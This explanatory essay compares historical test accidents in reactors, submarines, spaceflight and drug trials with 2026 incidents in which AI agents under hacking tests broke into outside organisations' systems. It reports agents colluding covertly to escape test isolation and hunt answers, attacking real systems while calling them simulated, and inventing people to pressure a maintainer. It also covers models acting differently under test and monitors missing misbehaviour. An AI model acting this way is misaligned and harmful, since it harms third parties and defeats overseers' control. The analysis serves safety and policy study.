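The commission's rule came five months after the SL-1 accident but nine years after a similar one. In June 1952, at Argonne, the laboratory that later designed SL-1, someone withdrew the central control rod of an experimental assembly by hand. Four people received radiation doses, two of them above 100 rads, but nobody died. According to Thompson and Beckerley, SL-1 was the third recorded accident in which someone withdrew a control rod by hand. They think SL-1 had the same flaw as the 1952 assembly partly because nobody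 had bothered to write the lesson down.

### The loss of the Thresher

USS Thresher, the first of a new class of fast, deep-diving nuclear submarines, sank about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States during a test dive after its overhaul. The exact cause remains unknown, but Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan told Congress what the Navy thinks happened (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003).

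The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints that had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. During the overhaul, the shipyard inspected 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the work did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent were substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. The Navy believes that at least one failed and flooded the engine room. Salt spray then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew could still have surfaced by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air probably froze and blocked the pipes.

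The shipyard had found about 20 bad joints before the Thresher's dive. People who hold the gradual-failure view rely on small, early failures like these, but the submarine went to sea with most of its joints unchecked.

SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine and help it recover from flooding. Workers must produce signed records of the materials, welding and tests for each part. The Navy will not certify even good work without these records. Officials outside the shipyard review the evidence before sea trials and again before unrestricted service, so the programme protects crews during testing as well as afterwards.

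Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. In the following 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate it would have lost about 13. This comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because early submarines were more dangerous and the Navy had lost only three in the 18 years after the Second World War. Even at the postwar rate, it would have lost six or seven.

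In the mid-1980s, after several incidents with certified parts, a review of the programme found that people had become complacent because of past success and were beginning to treat requirements as goals.

### Three changes after Apollo 1

The launch rehearsal that killed the Apollo 1 crew would have counted as hazardous under the new rule on pure oxygen, even though the rocket was unfuelled. NASA (1968) also required emergency training for test staff, and fire-fighting and rescue equipment at the launch pad.

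This rule covered the kind of test that had been allowed to go ahead, but it only added one more item to the list of known hazards. A new safety office offered better protection against unfamiliar combinations of conditions. It was independent of the managers running the flights, and it reviewed design, manufacturing and testing as well as flight.

NASA kept pure oxygen at 5 psi for space, partly because a mixture with nitrogen could give astronauts the bends if the cabin lost pressure quickly. It chose a mixture of 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen for the launch pad only after full-scale fire tests. At the pressure of the 1967 test, that mixture would have contained about 10 psi of oxygen instead of 16.7. This was still three times as much as in ordinary air, so NASA also strictly limited the flammable material in the cabin, which the Senate committee considered the most important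 change. Astronauts could open the new hatch outwards within seconds.

### Drug guidelines that covered the last accident

The European medicines regulator published draft guidelines a year after the TGN1412 trial in London and adopted them that July. It advised researchers to consider the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people when choosing a starting dose, and to leave time between dosing the first volunteers. Either precaution would have greatly reduced the harm in the TGN1412 trial.

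Neither would have helped much at Rennes, where the first dose was tiny and the injuries came after repeated doses. Jung and colleagues note that the earlier rules had focused on choosing a safe starting dose and on single-dose trials. Meanwhile, companies had increasingly combined single and repeated doses in one trial, which left less time to study the results of one stage before starting the next.

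The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) covers these later stages. Researchers must set a maximum exposure in advance for each part of a trial, and for healthy volunteers it should normally stay within the range in which the drug has its intended effect. If a drug works by blocking a target in the body, they should consider the point at which the block is complete. Under these rules, the highest dose planned at Rennes would have needed special justification. The guideline also calls for smaller dose increases if the amount of drug in the body rises faster than the dose.

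*The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline*, an account of a 2018 industry meeting, adds that the revision extended the practice of spacing out volunteers to repeated-dose trials. At Rennes, the gap would have needed to be at least five days to help, because the first man fell ill only after his fifth dose. The revised guideline took effect in February 2018, but it might not stop another drug that causes harm as late as fialuridine did.

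### Limits imposed from outside

The Army never accepted responsibility for the dead sheep near Dugway, so Congress acted without agreement on what had killed them. The law of November 1969 barred spending on any open-air test of lethal chemical agents in the United States until the Secretary of Defense had found the test necessary for national security. The country's health officials could review the danger to the public and recommend precautions, which the military then had to adopt. Congress also had to receive 30 days' notice. These rules let people outside the Army ask what would happen if a spray tank failed, and made tests much harder to arrange, though they would not have fixed a faulty tank. Open-air tests of nerve agent at Dugway ended at about the same time.

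Within weeks of the Bravo test in 1954, the task force enlarged the danger area around Bikini until it was more than 800 miles across. The Partial Test Ban Treaty did not follow until 1963, although India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a halt to testing a month after Bravo. The nuclear powers paused testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and then exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, more than three times Bravo's yield.

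The main obstacle was disagreement over inspections to detect secret underground tests. The treaty avoided the problem by permitting underground tests as long as their debris stayed within the testing country's borders. France and China did not sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty also owed a good deal to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, so the nine years between Bravo and the treaty are only a rough measure of how quickly governments responded to the accident.

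### What explains the delays

New safety rules seem to depend little on finding a clear cause. Investigators never established why the SL-1 control rod went up, what lit the Apollo fire or which part of the Thresher failed first, yet new rules followed all three accidents within a year. Daghlian's accident had an obvious cause but produced no lasting fix. In the other three cases, investigators only needed to identify a change that would have prevented the harm whatever the trigger, such as a control rod with less effect on the reactor or a cabin with less flammable material.

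The delays best match how much authority the rule-makers had over the work. Los Alamos, the Atomic Energy Commission, the Navy and NASA could each change their own procedures, and did so within a year. The European guidelines required consultation with companies and researchers in many countries and took about a year and a half. Bravo is the most useful comparison because the same accident led to both kinds of change. The task force redrew its own danger area within weeks, while the treaty, which needed the consent of rival governments, took more than nine years. But authority alone was not enough. Los Alamos had as much of it after Daghlian's death as after Slotin's. At SL-1, the Atomic Energy Commission's investigators found that the commission's staff had not clearly settled who was responsible for continuing safety reviews.

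Accidents that kill people seem more likely to lead to a rule. The rod accident at Argonne injured people but killed no one, and designers repeated the flaw. But deaths do not determine how quickly a rule follows. Congress acted within 20 months of the Dugway accident, which killed only sheep, as far as anyone has shown. The rule that followed Bravo took longer, even though Bravo's victims were known around the world within weeks.

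How much each fix disrupted the work explains some of the remaining differences in speed. After Apollo 1, NASA took at most 11 months to reclassify a test, about 14 to change the cabin gas and 20 to fly a crew in a capsule with a new hatch. Remote control at Los Alamos meant giving up experiments for most of a year, which may be why the laboratory did not adopt it until a second man had died. With so few accidents, though, it is impossible to separate these influences properly. The treaty, for example, was both the most disruptive change and the one that needed the most parties to agree.

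### Asilomar: rules before an accident

Biologists working with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, set rules before anything had gone wrong. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the danger better.

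About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous, such as those using DNA from highly infectious germs, should wait. Physical precautions ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms. As a biological precaution, researchers would use bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside a laboratory, which would protect the public even if someone spilled them.

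The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. That was 23 months after the scientists' letter, no faster than most of the rules that followed accidents, but the riskiest work had stopped before the guidelines came out. The pause was fairly easy to arrange because few laboratories could do the experiments and they lost little by waiting. The institutes could also withhold money from anyone they funded who broke the rules, though they had no such power over private companies.

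The National Institutes of Health began relaxing its guidelines on recombinant DNA research in 1978, as evidence suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. No known disease outbreak has come from this research, but that could be because the precautions worked or because the experiments would have been harmless without them.

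## AI systems that caused harm while being tested

AI companies paused some of their riskiest experiments in the summer of 2026, after models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. The accidents exposed outsiders' private data and passwords, but there are no reports of physical injury. The biologists at Asilomar, by contrast, had postponed their riskiest experiments before anything went wrong.

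Most of the accidents happened during tests of hacking ability, which developers run before release to find out how dangerous a model could be. For these tests, developers usually switch off some of the safeguards in the customer version, because the safeguards would hide what the model can do. The models were working as agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction.

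| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | From 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 July, Hugging Face; 21 July, OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki with posts | Before the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI, and separately a group of researchers | 4 September, the researchers |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | 30 July, Anthropic |
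| An early Anthropic model attacks real systems | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | September, Anthropic |
| Models at the UK AI Security Institute target real people | 25–28 July 2026 | The institute | 4 August, the institute |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on 898 hacking exercises when the models left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were looking for answers to the exercises. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

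The agents were supposed to work separately but had found a way to exchange messages. Of the exercises they discussed, 93 percent were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but kept going because they had read that the test also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores. Some agents refused to join in and wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical. At least one had doubts but dropped them when another agent told it to go ahead.

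California's attorney general alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the intruders accessed five customer datasets, but no other models, datasets or applications that its customers use. OpenAI's agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset, and one had earlier taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

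Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not yet know whose. It also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI says that a security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents' activity, that they connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and that they told Hugging Face and then the public by 21 July. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said on 21 July that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

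California instead claims in its complaint that OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The two accounts may be compatible, since OpenAI could have read Hugging Face's announcement before its own alert led it to the cause.

### Missed warnings

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. The security team rebuilt it and testing resumed, but the people leading the repair did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. By 8 July, the agents were back on the internet. The operators of the Sodium Reactor Experiment made a similar mistake in 1959, when they restarted the reactor after a power surge they could not explain.

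OpenAI already used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning in much of its training and internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident. The missing safeguards also made the test more dangerous than ordinary use. In a later experiment, giving the models the standard ChatGPT instructions and software could make them over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them.

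The German wiki incident became public only because outsiders found it. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a software developers' site that had been edited about 20 times in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had considered the episode similar to examples of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what developers intend) that it had already shared. The wiki's owners had more reason to want to know about the episode than readers of a research report did, though OpenAI's description of the behaviour may be fair.

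### Incidents at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Within two days it found three cases in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that an outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models did not need to break out of the test environment.

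In one case Claude took passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company, and then got further into that company's systems. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

The first search missed some records. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

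In July, Anthropic had called these incidents closer to operational failures than model failures, because Claude's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, after rerunning Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious software, from points partway through the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. The later judgement is more convincing because it rests on what the model did when the evidence changed rather than on the model's own explanation.

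In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was simulated. They were correct, so the result may not predict what they would do to a real target.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access to measure what a capable attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused.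 AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The activity went on for about three days before a security alert, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

About 1 in 12 of AISI's runs went wrong, compared with 6 of the 141,006 in Anthropic's first search, or about 1 in 23,500. This does not necessarily mean that the models behaved worse at AISI, because all of AISI's runs had a working internet connection and most of Anthropic's probably did not. Some of AISI's instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means. Impossible or apparently impossible tasks were common in these accidents. OpenAI's agents concentrated on exercises that no model had solved, and two of the Claude models had been unable to reach their intended targets. However, some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed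 to finish the task properly, so such tasks do not fully explain the accidents.

### Pauses and new safeguards

For two weeks, OpenAI stopped training its latest models intended for release with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have hacking abilities in the company's highest risk category, so it is unclear how long OpenAI would have paused for the break-in alone.

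OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for high-risk work. It also monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

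Anthropic also paused its hacking tests, and it paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new practices for outside testers. They should seal the test environment by default, confirm that the task has a solution, and watch each run as it happens. They should also tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet, because the instruction still applies if the model discovers an open connection. AISI is introducing similar controls, and its staff must now justify internet access for each test.

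Anthropic also investigated whether flawed training contributed to the incidents. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that earlier models could cheat on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations. Anthropic's ordinary models did not go as far. The result supports the idea that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to more dangerous behaviour, but it does not show that such training caused the real incidents.

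Monitoring a model's reasoning may become less effective. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated, although the company's newer live monitors caught such behaviour reliably. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much Astra's reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour. This makes physical and network isolation more important, because they do not depend on what a model writes down.

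### Whether the law required disclosure

AI companies published much of this information voluntarily, and the law probably did not require them to. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and a developer could easily argue that it did not qualify as the second kind of incident either.

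The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it broadly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki incident does not clearly fit either category. The break-in at Hugging Face looks more like a security breach, but the model mainly responsible was never on sale, so it is unclear whether the rules applied.

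On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Johnston would prefer to extend the existing laws, because a voluntary scheme lets companies decide what to disclose.

### California's lawsuit

Before California took legal action, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A public interest law nonprofit had also sued the company in a California court, alleging that OpenAI had known its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

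On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state alleges that in some of the incidents agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

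If these numbers are right, the public knew of at most about a third of the incidents. The other 53 or more were not necessarily as serious as the break-in at Hugging Face, and some may have affected only OpenAI. Details of each incident would make this easier to judge, but the state alleges that OpenAI refused to provide them. According to the complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company responded to subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

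OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also said that it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The incidents at Anthropic and AISI support OpenAI's first point, but they are not evidence against the allegation that it misled the public.

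The state wants fines of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI organisations it is suing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each organisation, the total would be only $400,000. It could instead count, for example, the number of people the company misled. The state is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations and a court order to change OpenAI's practices, and these could matter much more than the fines.

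### Proposed rules for training and internal use

Anthropic said in August that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more specific legislation in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let independent evaluators into their labs. The government could block dangerous training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These rules would apply before a model is released, which is the stage at which the accidents of 2026 happened. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning it would let established companies shape the rules in their own favour.

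Independent evaluators inside the labs could address the reporting problem most directly, because they might learn of incidents that a company had not disclosed. More outside testing would bring risks as well as benefits unless the testers also had to meet strict containment rules. Anthropic's four incidents happened in tests built by an outside company, and AISI was also an outside tester.

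## Do these accidents count against the view that AI failures will appear gradually?

Amodei proposes checks on AI models during training and internal use, a stage at which Narayanan and Kapoor expected little of the danger to arise. They base their view that serious AI failures will come late and start small on four claims, which they made in an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They restated the main claim that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

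- Benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed".
- Nobody trusts a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable at lesser ones.
- The first failures are therefore small, and people notice them.
- Companies, markets and regulators correct the fault before the stakes rise.

The claims depend on one another. For example, if a system can do harm before anyone has decided to trust it, its first failure may not be small.

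### Does harm wait for deployment?

Castle Bravo, SL-1 and the Rennes trial all caused harm before routine use, so the first claim is false as a universal rule. It is more accurate as a statement about when most harm occurs, since airliners and medicines have killed far more people in routine use than in testing.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to follow this pattern because a new capability affects society only after product design, adoption by users and changes in how organisations work, and each step gives people a chance to intervene. The agents that broke into Hugging Face skipped all of these steps because they needed only a route to the internet.

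In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept much of this. They write that they gave too little attention in their original essay to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now consider hacking an urgent danger because agents can carry it out autonomously. Their original reasoning may still hold for harms that require wide adoption, such as job losses.

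### Do systems prove themselves in small things first?

In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner asks it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. They argue that if it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would immediately shut it down and redesign it, so such a system would never get to make important decisions. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they broke into another company to look for test answers, but nobody shut them down immediately. In late May, staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and testing was still going on in July.

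The claim describes how organisations adopt technology, but testers often do the reverse and start with dangerous tasks and fewer safeguards. Nobody had decided to trust OpenAI's agents with access to other companies' systems, and Claude had internet access only because two companies had misunderstood each other.

Good results at low stakes can also mislead. At Rennes, the first twelve dose levels caused no trouble, and NASA had filled the Apollo cabin with pressurised oxygen four times before the fire. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help in finding the cases that doctors have missed. They use the example to explain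 why hospitals are slow to adopt complex AI, but it also shows that a badly flawed system can pass its early tests and reach patients.

Driverless cars fit the claim better. Their development took more than two decades, partly because safety concerns limited how far each round of testing could go beyond the last. Even so, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian during one of those rounds.

### Are early failures small and visible?

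AI failures have been small so far. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in had limited immediate consequences, but that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has a scale of five warning levels for loss of control, starting from Level 0 for normal operation. In its *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled evaluations, while Level 2 includes isolated incidents in production. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts three of the summer's incidents at Level 2. These incidents began in evaluations but reached real systems, so even a scale designed for such events does not separate testing from real-world use very cleanly.

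Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. They argue that the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. They are right about the harm, but the agents' incompetence is less reassuring than it sounds, because several attacks still went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic took from January to August to find one in its own records. Google announced in September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May (Millar, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, 2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI did not notice its agent's attack, which lasted for days (cited in Axios, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026). Developers will probably take even longer to find agents that are better at hiding.

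Late discovery can also make a change look more sudden than it was. An early Anthropic model attacked real systems in January 2026, but the public did not learn of it until September. In August, before this was known, The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) said that models had gone rogue in ways they could not have six months earlier.

People recognised warning signs before some of these accidents but not others. Shipyard inspectors found bad pipe joints before the Thresher sank, and Soviet engineers measured the control-rod effect before Chernobyl. But in the London drug trial, the first failure that anyone recognised put six men in intensive care.

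### Do institutions correct failures in time?

A small failure helps only if people fix its cause before a worse one happens. At Los Alamos, Slotin's accident came nine months after Daghlian's, and the laboratory took another eleven months to start working by remote control.

Officials responded quickly to the AI incidents. By early November 2026, less than four months after the Hugging Face break-in, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual states had opened inquiries, according to *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). But inquiries do not themselves impose rules, and Nguyen and colleagues worry that investigators who concentrate on "rogue" agents will overlook the managers who decided how to run the tests.

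The companies' response was mixed. Anthropic paused some training, and OpenAI published its own investigation alongside one by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, according to Fortune. But a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pressing for a quick release of its latest model, according to Axios. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) describes an October hearing at which former insiders told the New York City Council that safety fixes may be "duct tape that will fall off later". OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how big the risk was.

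Narayanan and Kapoor's examples suggest that correction works when people can readily trace harm to its source. People can usually trace a transport accident to a product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. The harms of social media are much harder to attribute, and regulators have been slow to act on them. AI test accidents fall somewhere in between. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack within days of the victim's announcement, but some of the organisations whose systems Claude entered had not noticed, so they could not have complained.

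### Three arguments that the danger can precede release

Besides listing dangers before release, METR points out that some risks are easier to reverse than others. A company can stop its customers or staff from misusing a model by withdrawing their access, but once a model is trained, thieves can steal it even if nobody is using it. METR therefore wants companies to forecast what a model will be able to do and avoid developing models that their precautions cannot handle.

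The best reply is that a stolen or misbehaving model still has to get past everyone else's defences. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing emails, which filters and browser protections can stop even if no one controls the AI that wrote them. Some outside defences did work in 2026. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and the software maintainer refused the malicious code that AISI's agent pressed them to accept.

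But these defences were not fully ready. Platformer reports that Hugging Face had to use Chinese models against its attackers because the US government had made companies limit the cybersecurity abilities of the leading American ones. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that restricting AI can deprive defenders of tools they need. Relying on outside defences also means that people who never agreed to take part in a test must protect themselves from it.

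Developers can also add their own defences around a model to limit what it can do, whatever its aims, which researchers call AI control. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said that AI control did not seem particularly hard to achieve, even without alignment (making a model's aims match what people intend). They still think that known methods would have prevented the break-in, but now say that control is not a solved problem and will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest enough. Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, reports that researchers are less hopeful and say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

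Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models, raised a different worry in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025). They expected that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first, including for AI research. A misaligned system doing that research could influence its successors before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

Defenders of the gradual-failure view can answer that the 2026 incidents were small and also happened inside companies. But a break-in has a victim who may raise the alarm, as Hugging Face did. If an AI system quietly damaged its developer's research, nobody outside the company would have a reason to complain.

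A second answer is that AI cannot yet do enough research on its own for this to matter much. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced in a test of open-ended research. This may not remain true. The 2025 guide acknowledges its whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) makes a similar exception, defending the framework "unless and until" such a break occurs.

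Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers who have long warned about advanced AI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that methods that work on AI systems too weak to overpower humanity may fail on the first system strong enough to do so, and that nobody would get a second attempt. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs.

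Past test accidents were all limited, and many led to fixes, but this is weak support for the view that AI failures will appear gradually, because an accident that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it. A more persuasive argument for that view is that AI systems may not jump suddenly from weak to overwhelmingly strong, in which case people would see and correct serious failures along the way. That depends on how evenly AI improves. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they underestimated how quickly its abilities could grow in particular areas, such as hacking.

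The physicists who considered whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere also had only one attempt. They couldn't learn from small failures and had to rely on calculation, but nobody has a comparable calculation for AI.

### How AI differs from bombs, reactors and drugs

The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) sums up Narayanan and Kapoor's case as being that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for society to have a road map. Several differences limit the comparison, and they do not all favour the same side.

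A bomb releases its energy at once, and SL-1's power surge was over before anyone could react. People can stop software, and AISI's staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the unauthorised activity had already gone on for about three days. For AI, at least so far, noticing a problem quickly matters more than stopping it quickly once it is noticed.

Software is also easy to copy. A developer can send a correction to every copy it controls, whereas the Navy had to inspect and repair submarines one joint at a time. But the developer can't recall a stolen copy, which can itself be copied. A stolen model is therefore more like the smallpox at Aralsk than like a bomb, because the amount that escapes hardly limits the eventual harm.

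Investigators can replay an AI accident, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. This gives them an advantage over the investigators of Slotin's accident, who could not repeat the experiment exactly.

Unlike plutonium, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that one Claude model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. It did so most often in tests of dangerous behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in use, much as the health of monkeys given TGN1412 was weak evidence of how the drug would affect people. Mistaking real systems for a test is also dangerous. In the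 2026 accidents, Claude attacked real systems while describing them as a simulation.

In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called such deception an engineering problem. They argued that developers can examine a model's internal workings and that advances in AI also make deception easier to detect. Both are advantages, but developers would need to keep them as models improve. OpenAI has already found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about possible misbehaviour.

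Prototypes of older machines were often small, which limited the harm when they failed. But an AI model under test can be as powerful as any on sale, so the newest and least familiar system may also be able to do the most damage. OpenAI describes the unreleased model mainly responsible for the break-in as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was running with reduced safeguards.

AI developers also run far more tests. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs, while Operation Castle consisted of six explosions. Many runs make it easier to find small faults, but they also give rare failures more chances to happen. Laplace's rule, which assumes no other knowledge, extends to a whole series of attempts. After *n* runs without a catastrophe, the probability that the next *m* runs also pass without one is

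*(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)*

When *m* equals *n*, this is almost exactly one half. After 141,006 runs without a catastrophe, there would therefore be about an even chance of at least one in the next 141,006 runs. Developers have much more information than the rule uses, so the real risk is probably far lower. But the rule also treats every run as alike, and each new model is being tested for the first time.

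### False, too narrow, or wrong about the worst cases

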